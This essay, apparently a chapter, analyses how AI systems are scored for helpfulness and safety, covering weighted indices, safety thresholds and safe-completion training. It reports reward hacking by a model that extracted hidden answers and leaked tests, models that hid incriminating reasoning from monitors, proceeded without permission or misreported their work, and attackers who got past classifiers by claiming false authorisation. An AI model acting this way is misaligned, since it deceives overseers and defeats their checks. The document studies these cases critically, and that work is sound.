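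The attacker is misusing Fable 5.1, and part of it has also malfunctioned. Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that check for dangerous exchanges, should have blocked his request and didn't. The model may have failed too. In Anthropic's tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so if the attacker stated his plan openly, the model should probably have refused. If he posed as a security tester hired by the hospital, it is harder to say whether the model failed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

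Suppose instead that the attacker is a vetted Mythos 5.1 customer who lied on his application. The system grants his request because Anthropic relaxed the relevant safeguard for customers like him. This is still misuse, but every part of the system may have worked correctly, since the people who vetted him made the mistake. He can get the same help from the same weights as an attacker who exposed a fault in the product.

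Under Houkes and Vermaas's ICE theory, break-ins could count as a function of Fable 5.1. If the first attacker posts his method online, explains why it works and vouches for it, he has communicated a use plan, and his readers may be justified in saying that Fable 5.1 can serve as a tool for break-ins. The theory would still class this as improper use, because the plan has no social standing. Preston would similarly call the break-in a system function. It would become a proper function only if such uses came to explain why people keep producing systems of this type, as they might if criminals began sharing stolen copies.

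The safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless requests. For example, a classifier might block a student's harmless question to Fable 5.1 about cybersecurity. Anthropic expects this to happen because it chose a wide safety margin, but it still counts the block as a false positive, meaning that the classifier blocked a use it is not intended to block. The classifier has made a mistake by its own standard, although the system as a whole is working as designed. Like Vaesen's old word processor, a system that works as designed can still be a poor tool for the person using it.

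Anthropic says it chose between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 according to context, testing Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to match what the public gets. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary of its report, but as having none in a later passage. If Anthropic ran its tests without safeguards that vetted customers have, the scores don't exactly describe the product those customers use. A capability score from Mythos 5.1 beside a safety score from Fable 5.1 would also misleadingly look like the record of one system, when nobody can use a system that has both.

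| Account of function | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 works well if |
|---|---|
| Intentional, counting designers only | it does what Anthropic intended, which for Fable 5.1 includes blocking certain tasks |
| Selection-history | it does what led people to keep making earlier models of its kind |
| Causal-role | the account sets no standard; it says only what the system contributes to a larger one that we have chosen |
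| ICE | people who follow a justified plan for using it reach the plan's goal |
| Preston's two kinds of function | it does what established patterns of use have kept such systems in production for; new uses set no standard yet |
| Relative to the question | it serves the goal behind the question, provided that somebody stated the goal before testing |

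## The case for one overall score

A hospital may want an AI system to be both helpful and safe, but it signs a contract for only one system. Suppose it is choosing among three, and a tester has scored each for helpfulness (the share of ordinary requests it handles correctly) and safety (the share of dangerous requests it declines).

| System | Helpfulness | Safety | Overall, equal weights | Overall, 0.6 on helpfulness | Overall, 0.4 on helpfulness |
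|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

To get an overall score, the tester multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with the two weights adding up to 1. Equal weights give a three-way tie, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness puts A first, and a weight of 0.4 puts C first. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. No system here dominates another, so the hospital gives something up whichever one it picks.

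### Choosing is already trading

If the hospital picks A over C, it gains 0.35 in helpfulness and loses 0.35 in safety. It has accepted that exchange even if nobody wrote down a weight. If its preferences follow a weighted sum, its weight on helpfulness must be at least a half.

The main argument for an overall score is that people make this trade anyway, and a formula lets others see it and object to it. A nurse who thinks safety should count for more can name the weight she would use and show that C would then win. If the purchasing committee reports only that it considered all the relevant factors, she has nothing specific to disagree with.

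One purchase may not reveal a committee's exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. The committee may have chosen a system because it liked the salesman, and next year it may pick one like C for no better reason. That seems true of many committees, and it is a reason to write the formula down. An institution that trades safety for helpfulness one year and does the reverse the next ought to be able to explain what changed.

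Developers face the same trade-off. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that improving safety can reduce accuracy, and that there is no framework for managing such trade-offs. A weighted sum is at least a simple framework, although someone still has to justify the weights.

### Weights that express priorities

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index for language models. It works like the hospital's formula but has more parts. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25 per cent. Within knowledge work, 15 per cent goes to AA-Briefcase, which uses tasks from business projects lasting several weeks, and 5 per cent to questions about long professional documents.

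The company chose to give coding a weight of 25 per cent, and no experiment could show that this is the right figure. A customer who never writes code can choose another. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, from category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. An office that gave knowledge work 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each would score the same model at 34.8.

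Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for single professions, such as law and finance, and weights each capability by how often it appears in that field's real tasks. Frequency is a reason for choosing those weights, but not a conclusive one, because a bank may rarely need a system to notice fraud and still care about that more than anything the system does daily.

Published weights also let a reader work out how much each test contributed to a result. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra's hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model answers wrongly when it should admit that it doesn't know, was 51 per cent, against 92 per cent for Sol. Avoiding hallucination had a weight of 5 per cent, so that improvement supplied about two of the six points.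 Astra also led by 19 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. Terminal-Bench had a weight of 10 per cent, so that lead supplied nearly two more points, which a reader who will never use a model that way can subtract.

None of the four categories in version 5.0.1 is safety. One evaluation, AutomationBench-AA, includes a limited safety check. Its office tasks span several business programs, and a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition it was supposed to leave intact. But its weight is only 5 per cent, so a system that helped with every dangerous request could still come first.

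In December 2026 the company launched a separate Safety Index. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are so serious. The company plots safety against intelligence on a chart instead of adding the two scores together.

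I doubt the chart shows that even professional index makers won't combine capability with safety, though a critic could read it that way.

The Safety Index itself combines two conflicting things that users want, so the company accepts combining such goals in one score and leaves only the final trade-off to the reader. The company also made this easier by starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns and omitting matters of judgement such as bias.

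### Estimating one ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also gives each model a single number. Epoch assumes that each model has an underlying ability and estimates it from the model's results on many benchmarks, without weighting those benchmarks by anybody's priorities.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, set out a common version for single questions. The probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly is

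*p* = logistic(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent when *a* is 1 and 95 per cent when *a* is 3. A computer searches for the values that best fit the models' right and wrong answers. Epoch fits a similar curve to scores on whole benchmarks, which lets it place two models on one scale even if they took different tests.

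This can work better than averaging. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answers in the answer key, and the method gives such questions little influence. They also choose questions to suit each model's level. With ten questions per benchmark, their predictions of a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same capability were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method.

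An estimate of a single ability depends on the assumption that there is one. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call people who make this assumption intelligence realists. Intelligence pluralists think that there are many capacities, each tied to its context, and that no single measure covers them all. Hofmann and colleagues have some evidence for pluralism, because fitting one ability across their six benchmarks worked worse than fitting a separate ability for each. This doesn't refute Epoch's index, since they fitted their curves to 102 models without the later training that makes a model an assistant, and they wanted to track models during training.

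Oldenburg and colleagues treat combining scores across fields as a sign of realism. This interpretation fits Epoch's index better than it fits the Intelligence Index. A cook can rate knives by giving 60 per cent of the weight to how well they carve mutton and 40 per cent to how well they carve pork, without believing in a general carving ability. A pluralist about intelligence can likewise use a weighted sum, as long as the weights reflect what somebody wants.

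The two kinds of index can look alike. Legg and Hutter, whose work Oldenburg and colleagues discuss, define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*<sub>*μ*</sub>*V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>, where *V* is how well agent *π* does in environment *μ* and *w* is that environment's weight. The formula defines an ability, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

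Even with a perfect estimate of ability, the hospital wouldn't know which system to buy. A model that becomes better at breaking into computers gains ability in Epoch's sense. A benchmark influences the estimate by separating more able models from less able ones, whether or not the skill it tests matters to anyone. The formula also requires *a* to be positive, so it couldn't fit a safety test on which more able models did worse.

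### What a weighted sum requires

The economist Gérard Debreu (1960) and the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), worked out when adding up a value for each criterion correctly represents a person's preferences. With three or more criteria, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that how the person trades some criteria against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest.

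Suppose the hospital adds a third criterion, how much a system can do without supervision. The hospital might give up five points of safety for five of helpfulness if the system only drafts letters, but refuse the same trade if it can also order drugs. Preferential independence then fails, and no sum of separate values will match what the hospital wants. With only two criteria, there is no third one to hold fixed, so Keeney and Raiffa use a different condition, roughly that trades in different parts of the range have to be consistent with each other.

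These conditions allow the value of a score to be any increasing function of it. Adding the raw scores also requires a rise in helpfulness from 0.55 to 0.65 to be worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95. The hospital may value the second rise more, because its staff will check everything a system says if it is wrong almost half the time, and the last few points may be what lets them stop checking. The hospital can instead decide what each level of helpfulness is worth and add those values.

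The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building national indices, warns that weights in a sum work as rates of exchange. People tend to read them as statements of importance instead. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, one point of helpfulness makes up for one and a half points of safety. If the tester starts reporting safety out of 100 instead of out of 1, its weight has to be divided by 100 to keep the same rate.

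The Intelligence Index contains a less obvious exchange rate. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. At a weight of 15 per cent, another 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index, the same as a gain of 7.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of each rating point without changing the published weight.

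Equal weights also set an exchange rate, and it is sometimes surprising. Suppose the hospital's staff send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. System A would handle about 350,000 more ordinary requests than C and comply with 35 more dangerous ones. If the two systems tie, one dangerous answer counts as much as 10,000 failures to help. That may be far too lenient if the dangerous answer could kill a patient, or too strict if it only repeats what is in a textbook. Once the hospital has this figure, it can debate whether the rate is right.

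Some testers use the scores themselves to put different tests on a common scale. Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Encoder vs Decoder*, compared language models on tasks in several Germanic languages. They object to plain averages because tests differ in range and spread, so a test with widely scattered scores has more effect on the result. Their method measures the gap between models on each test in standard deviations, which show how widely the scores on that test are spread.

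Measuring scores in standard deviations makes sense for comparing results across languages, but it could mislead the hospital. If every system on the market refused between 94 and 96 per cent of dangerous requests, a one-point gap would be large in standard deviations and could outweigh a serious difference in helpfulness. The standard deviation depends on which other systems are for sale, not on how much harm a dangerous answer does.

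### When a score is only a ranking

When we use a weighted sum, we also assume that differences between scores are meaningful. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes we can make to their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order counts, so we may make any change that preserves it. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences count as well, so we may only multiply by a positive number and add a constant, as we do to convert to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so we may only multiply by a positive number.

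Later measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if no allowed change of scale turns it from true to false. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test, because 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" passes.

Suppose the hospital's safety score is only a ranking. Squaring it is then allowed, since C still comes first and A last. So is taking its square root. The equal-weight means come out like this:

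| System | Safety as reported | Safety squared | Square root of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.63 | **0.84** |
| B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.75 | **0.73** | 0.76 |

Squaring the safety scores makes C the winner, and taking their square roots makes A the winner, without any new tests. If the safety scores show only how the systems rank, "C has the best overall score" is not meaningful. Replacing the scores with ranks before combining them creates other problems, including the one described by Arrow's theorem.

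Some published safety scores start as ordered grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts graded AI companies from A (4.0) to F (0). Averaging those numbers assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal improvements. The panel may intend that, but it doesn't follow from the letters alone.

The hospital's safety score may have this problem too, even though it is based on a count. A score of 0.95 means that the system declined 95 of a hundred dangerous requests, and squaring the score would lose that meaning. But the hospital wants to know how much harm to expect, and the five requests that got through may be the worst of the hundred. As a measure of expected harm, the score may only rank systems, and it may rank them wrongly.

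A defender of overall scores can answer that the tester should weight each request by the harm it could do. Differences between scores would then be meaningful, at least if the estimates of harm are good. Estimating harm is hard, but anyone who chooses between A and C on the basis of harm needs the same estimates, even without a formula.

It is clearer what kind of scale an index like Epoch's uses. In the formula above, the predicted probabilities don't change if we add the same constant to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every *a*. The abilities therefore form an interval scale, so it is meaningless to call one model twice as able as another.

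### Geometric means

An average can also depend on what the tester compares the results with. Philip Fleming and John Wallace showed this for computer speeds in "How Not to Lie with Statistics" (1986). Suppose one computer runs two programs in 2 and 20 seconds, and another runs them in 4 and 10. Relative to the first computer, the second takes 2 times and 0.5 times as long, which averages 1.25, so it seems 25 per cent slower. Relative to the second computer, the first takes 0.5 times and 2 times as long, which also averages 1.25, so each computer seems 25 per cent slower than the other.

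Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for such ratios. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1 whichever computer we use as the baseline, so the contradiction disappears. But the computer engineer James E. Smith objected in 1988 that a summary of speed should follow the total time. The two computers tie on the geometric mean, but somebody who runs each program once waits 22 seconds with the first and 14 with the second.

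For the hospital's three systems, the geometric means are 0.73 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.72 for C, so B ranks first. No weighted sum could put B alone in first place, because A beats B if helpfulness has more than half the weight, and C beats B if it has less than half. A hospital could reasonably prefer B because it has no serious weakness, but a weighted sum can't represent that preference.

According to the OECD handbook, a sum lets a high score on one criterion fully compensate for a low score on another, while a geometric mean lets it compensate only partly. With a geometric mean, raising the lower score also increases the overall score more than raising the higher one by the same amount.

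The geometric mean needs a true zero, and the ranking can depend on which zero the tester uses. Suppose the tester reports failures instead of successes. A then has failure rates of 0.10 and 0.40, B has 0.25 and 0.25, and C has 0.45 and 0.05. The geometric means are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. Lower is now better, so C comes first and B last. The ordinary mean is 0.25 for all three, a tie as before. Before it can call either formula correct, the hospital has to decide whether to favour systems without a serious weakness, as the geometric mean of successes does, or systems that are nearly perfect at something, as the geometric mean of failures does.

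### When the formula changes

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index in September 2026. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol also had 61. A summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* called the two models' performance similar.

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and the questions about professional documents, and dropped a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered. Version 4.3 followed within days, with harder Terminal-Bench tasks and AutomationBench-AA in place of an older test. Astra scored 53 on that version, and Sol scored 47.

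Astra's score fell eight points because the tests had become harder, so plotting the old and new scores on one graph would wrongly suggest that Astra had got worse. The comparison with Sol also changed from a tie to a clear lead, entirely because the company changed which tests it used and how it weighted them. Version 5.0.1 has since changed both the tests and the weights again.

On Hacker News, one anonymous commenter accused Artificial Analysis of rushing out a new index because the tie looked silly. Another thought the old index was clearly bad but changing it like this was unscientific. Artificial Analysis says it was bringing forward changes planned for version 5, and that each one stands on its own merits. It may well be right about the tests. Still, a tester who changes a formula just after an awkward result is hard to tell apart from a manufacturer who changes a product's stated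 purpose after it fails.

The critics could make this complaint because the company publishes its tests and weights. If it had only issued a ranking based on its experts' judgement, Astra could have moved ahead of Sol without anyone outside knowing why. Publishing the formula doesn't make the weights right, but a tester can earn more trust by setting the weights before testing a new model and, when the formula changes, scoring older models under both the old and new versions.

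The OECD handbook also recommends checking how far a ranking depends on the choices behind it. In the hospital's case, A ranks above C if helpfulness gets more than half the weight and below C if it gets less. Knowing this is more useful to the purchasing committee than any of the nine overall scores in the first table.

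## The case for treating safety as a limit

Suppose a developer sells the hospital a system, B, that scored 0.75 for both helpfulness and safety, and a year later replaces it with system A, which scored 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.60 for safety. The equally weighted average is still 0.75, but the new system complies with 40 of every hundred dangerous requests, up from 25. Better-drafted letters don't help anyone harmed as a result of the extra 15. People who treat safety as a limit think that helpfulness shouldn't make up for such failures.

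### Purpose or limit

Some products, such as smoke alarms and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, are for safety. An assistant is for helping people with whatever they want done, and people don't use one in order to be refused. The demand for safety therefore seems to come from outside the assistant's function, like Vaesen's rule that a shaver shouldn't electrocute its owner.

We usually want an artefact to serve its purpose as well as possible, whereas a limit only has to be met. Somebody buying a kettle wants one that won't give her a shock, and if two kettles both meet that requirement, she chooses the one that boils faster. This test doesn't always separate purposes from limits. Some people pay extra for a car that does better in a crash than the law requires, so safety can set a minimum and still count as a merit above it.

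The most direct argument for a limit is that capability can make a grave failure worse. If a system agrees to help with a poisoning, its knowledge of chemistry makes the help dangerous. A weighted sum still gives the system points for that knowledge, which partly cancel the penalty for agreeing.

It also matters whether the person who benefits is the one who bears the risk. A heart patient who takes aspirin accepts a risk of bleeding to reduce her own risk of a heart attack. When the hospital picks a more helpful but less safe system, its staff get the help, while a dangerous answer may harm a stranger who never agreed to the risk.

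This argument is weaker when a failure to help is also dangerous. If system A's extra answers include warnings about drugs that are dangerous together, choosing a safer but less helpful system could also lead to deaths. A defender of limits can count missed warnings as safety failures, but the hospital still has to weigh one kind of harm against another. The case for a limit is strongest when the help is mostly a convenience and a safety failure would cause grave harm to somebody else.

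### Four rules

The strictest rule gives safety absolute priority. We compare systems on safety first and look at helpfulness only to break a tie. A more common rule sets a bar, rejects every system below it, and ranks the rest by helpfulness. We could also multiply the two scores, so that a system with no safety at all gets zero however helpful it is. System C, which scored 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, does well or badly depending on the rule:

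| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for safety | Third | Second | **First** |
| Bar of 0.7, then helpfulness | Fails | **First** | Second |
| Bar of 0.9, then helpfulness | Fails | Fails | **First** |
| Product of the two scores | 0.54 | **0.56** | 0.52 |

The product is the square of the geometric mean, so it ranks the systems in the same order. It gives A and C nearly equal scores, although A complies with eight times as many dangerous requests. Enough helpfulness can offset any safety score other than zero, so only a score of zero works as a limit.

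The remaining rule counts only the tasks that a system completes without a violation. We can't apply it to A, B and C, because the tester measured their helpfulness and safety on different requests. Suppose a system attempts 100 office tasks, completes 80 of them, and avoids a violation in 60. It could have completed anywhere from 40 to 60 without a violation. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 48, which is right only if violations are equally common among the tasks it completes and the tasks it doesn't. If the system mostly breaks rules to finish hard tasks, the true number is lower. The tester should therefore count the tasks completed without a violation directly.

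### Safe completions

OpenAI has trained models using a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company previously trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked badly when the intention was unclear. The paper shows that OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details in response to one wording of a question but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

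The newer method judges the answer instead. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *s* measures how far the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The other factor, *h*, measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can score well on *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative, so a good refusal can earn a high reward.

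To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions, though those two differ in many other ways. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, removed identifying details, and had each model answer every prompt four times. Another model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

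The results depended on the user's apparent intent. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 for every type of intent, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

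A model can score higher on helpfulness for malicious prompts without giving the user any of the help they wanted. On the grading scale, a flat refusal scores 1, and a refusal that also teaches the user something about safety scores 2.

The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. A count of violations would not show this difference. Because GPT-5 Thinking was generally a stronger model than o3, the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method. In that comparison, the safe-completion model matched the other model on safety with these prompts and was about half a point more helpful.

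### How strict a product is

Yuan and colleagues say that their method aims to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but their formula is less strict because it multiplies helpfulness (*h*) by safety (*s*). An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 earns 0.54, while a fully safe answer with *h* = 0.5 earns 0.50, so training favours the borderline violation. At *s* = 0.6, an answer earns more than a fully safe one if it is more than about 1.7 times as helpful.

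A severe violation earns nothing if the grader judges the answer correctly, but the grader can miss things. Suppose a detailed answer has *h* = 0.9, and the grader has a one-in-ten chance of finding a severe violation in it and otherwise scores it as fully safe. Its average reward is 0.81, which is more than a certainly safe answer with *h* = 0.8 would earn. The model can therefore learn to give more helpful answers that carry a small risk of a severe violation.

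A product still makes sense in training because it rewards each step towards safety. If every violation earned zero, a model that moved from exact instructions to vague hints would get no credit for the improvement, so training would do little to encourage it. This fits the finding that unsafe answers became milder under the product. The same reason doesn't apply to scoring a finished system, because a buyer isn't training it.

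Safe RLHF, an older method from 2023, comes closer to treating safety as a limit. Yuan and colleagues describe it as treating safety as a cost with a Lagrangian constraint. Such methods generally maximise helpfulness minus λ times the cost, where λ is a weight that rises while the cost is above a chosen ceiling and falls while it is below. This resembles a weighted sum, except that the developer chooses the ceiling and training finds the weight. If the ceiling applies to the average cost, a model can stay under it and still give a few terrible answers among thousands of harmless ones.

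### Helpfulness among the safe answers

Yuan and colleagues report "helpfulness given safe output", an average that leaves out unsafe answers so that they don't get credit for being useful. But each model's average then covers a different set of answers, depending on which of its answers were unsafe.

Suppose a tester gives two models the same ten requests, six easy to answer safely and four hard. The first model answers the easy ones perfectly, scoring 4 on each, and gives dangerous answers to the rest. Its helpfulness given safe output is 4.0. The second model does equally well on the easy requests and gives safe but limited answers to the hard ones, scoring 2 on each. Its average is 3.2, so it looks less helpful because it stayed safe where the first model didn't. If the tester instead counts each unsafe answer as zero and divides by all ten requests, the averages are 2.4 and 3.2, and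 the better model ranks first.

This problem probably doesn't explain the gains in the study. Where the safe-completion model was safer, its extra safe answers should have come mostly from harder prompts, which would tend to lower its average. The researchers also asked reviewers to compare the two models' answers to the same 2,000 prompts, mostly chosen to test help with wrongdoing, without leaving any answers out. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal model's 30 per cent, with the rest ties. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87 per cent of the refusal model's. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so they weren't merely applying the company's own standard.

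### When breaking the rules counts as failing

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. If the model cheats on a task, METR normally marks the attempt as a failure.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

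When METR counted cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was over 270 hours. METR also tried discarding the attempts that involved cheating, which gave 71 hours and an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because the discards left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. This is the selection problem again, since the model's behaviour determined which results remained.

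METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but the choice between them affects how the model compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is more than an order of magnitude higher.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure suits an employer who wants the work done honestly, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is no use to her. The rule is less suitable for someone worried about dangerous capabilities, because a model may cheat on a task it could have completed properly, and marking that as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly from benchmark results that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend,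 and didn't rely on the low figure for reassurance.

The rule also depends on testers detecting cheating. A model that hid its cheating better would score higher without becoming more honest or more skilled. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Any limit has this weakness, since testers can enforce it only against violations that somebody notices.

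### Limits on release

Developers also use limits to decide what to sell. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for handling severe risks, sets levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at that level.

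The Critical level is a threshold on capability, and OpenAI can release a model that crosses it only after putting stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it worked on these safeguards, then judged them sufficient. Its evidence included a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been too low.

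The company also limited who could use the dangerous part. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced features would go to a small group of testers. This limit takes less away from users than withholding the whole model would, because a novelist, for example, loses nothing by it. But OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers.

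OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) claimed a Pareto improvement over Sol in handling unsafe requests and avoiding refusals of harmless ones, meaning that neither got worse. It also reported that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. So OpenAI didn't require a new model to be at least as good as the old one in every respect that matters for safety.

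OpenAI's decision about its next model is a clearer case of a limit. In late September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy" than before on difficult tasks, but sometimes carried on without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave up the extra persistence, which was worth money to its customers, because the model fell short of that bar.

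Jain also said that there is a trade-off in anything to do with safety. This remark is compatible with the earlier one, though it might suggest that OpenAI weighed persistence against caution. Engineers can make that trade-off while they build a model, and managers can still refuse to release the result if it falls below a fixed standard.

The standard OpenAI applied is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. So OpenAI may have set a fixed threshold, or it may have required the new model to do at least as well as the last.

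The next release makes the second explanation less likely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after OpenAI held back its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been mild enough this time for the model to meet the same standard, or OpenAI may have changed the standard. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published a figure.

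GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that a safety limit can make a model less useful to some honest users. In OpenAI's own test on recent flaws in browser software, the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded with tighter restrictions, and it acknowledges that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

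Restrictions on honest users can even make other people less safe. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports a complaint from some security researchers that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders leave them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. If the researchers are right, a developer should measure how much harm a restriction prevents overall, as well as how many dangerous requests it blocks.

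### Are thresholds arbitrary?

A minimum safety score of 0.9 doesn't reflect how anyone values safety. It rejects a system that scores 0.89 and accepts one that scores 0.90, although they are almost equally safe. It also gives no credit for improving from 0.90 to 0.99, except to break a tie, even though that improvement would prevent nine out of every ten dangerous answers.

A tester can easily fix part of this by also counting differences in safety above the bar. The hospital could reject every system that scores below 0.7 on safety, which would exclude A whatever the weights, and rank the others by a weighted sum. With equal weights, B and C would tie at 0.75, and slightly more weight on safety would put C first.

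The bar is still a sharp cutoff, but it isn't arbitrary. If the hospital expects a hundred dangerous requests a year, a bar of 0.9 allows about ten dangerous answers. Its managers can ask whether they could catch all ten before anybody came to harm, and raise the bar if they couldn't. This can give them a very good reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.6, even if they have no reason to prefer 0.90 to 0.91.

The exact figure often makes no difference either. Any bar above 0.60 and up to 0.75 selects B, and any bar above 0.75 and up to 0.95 selects C, so the hospital only needs to decide which range the bar should fall in.

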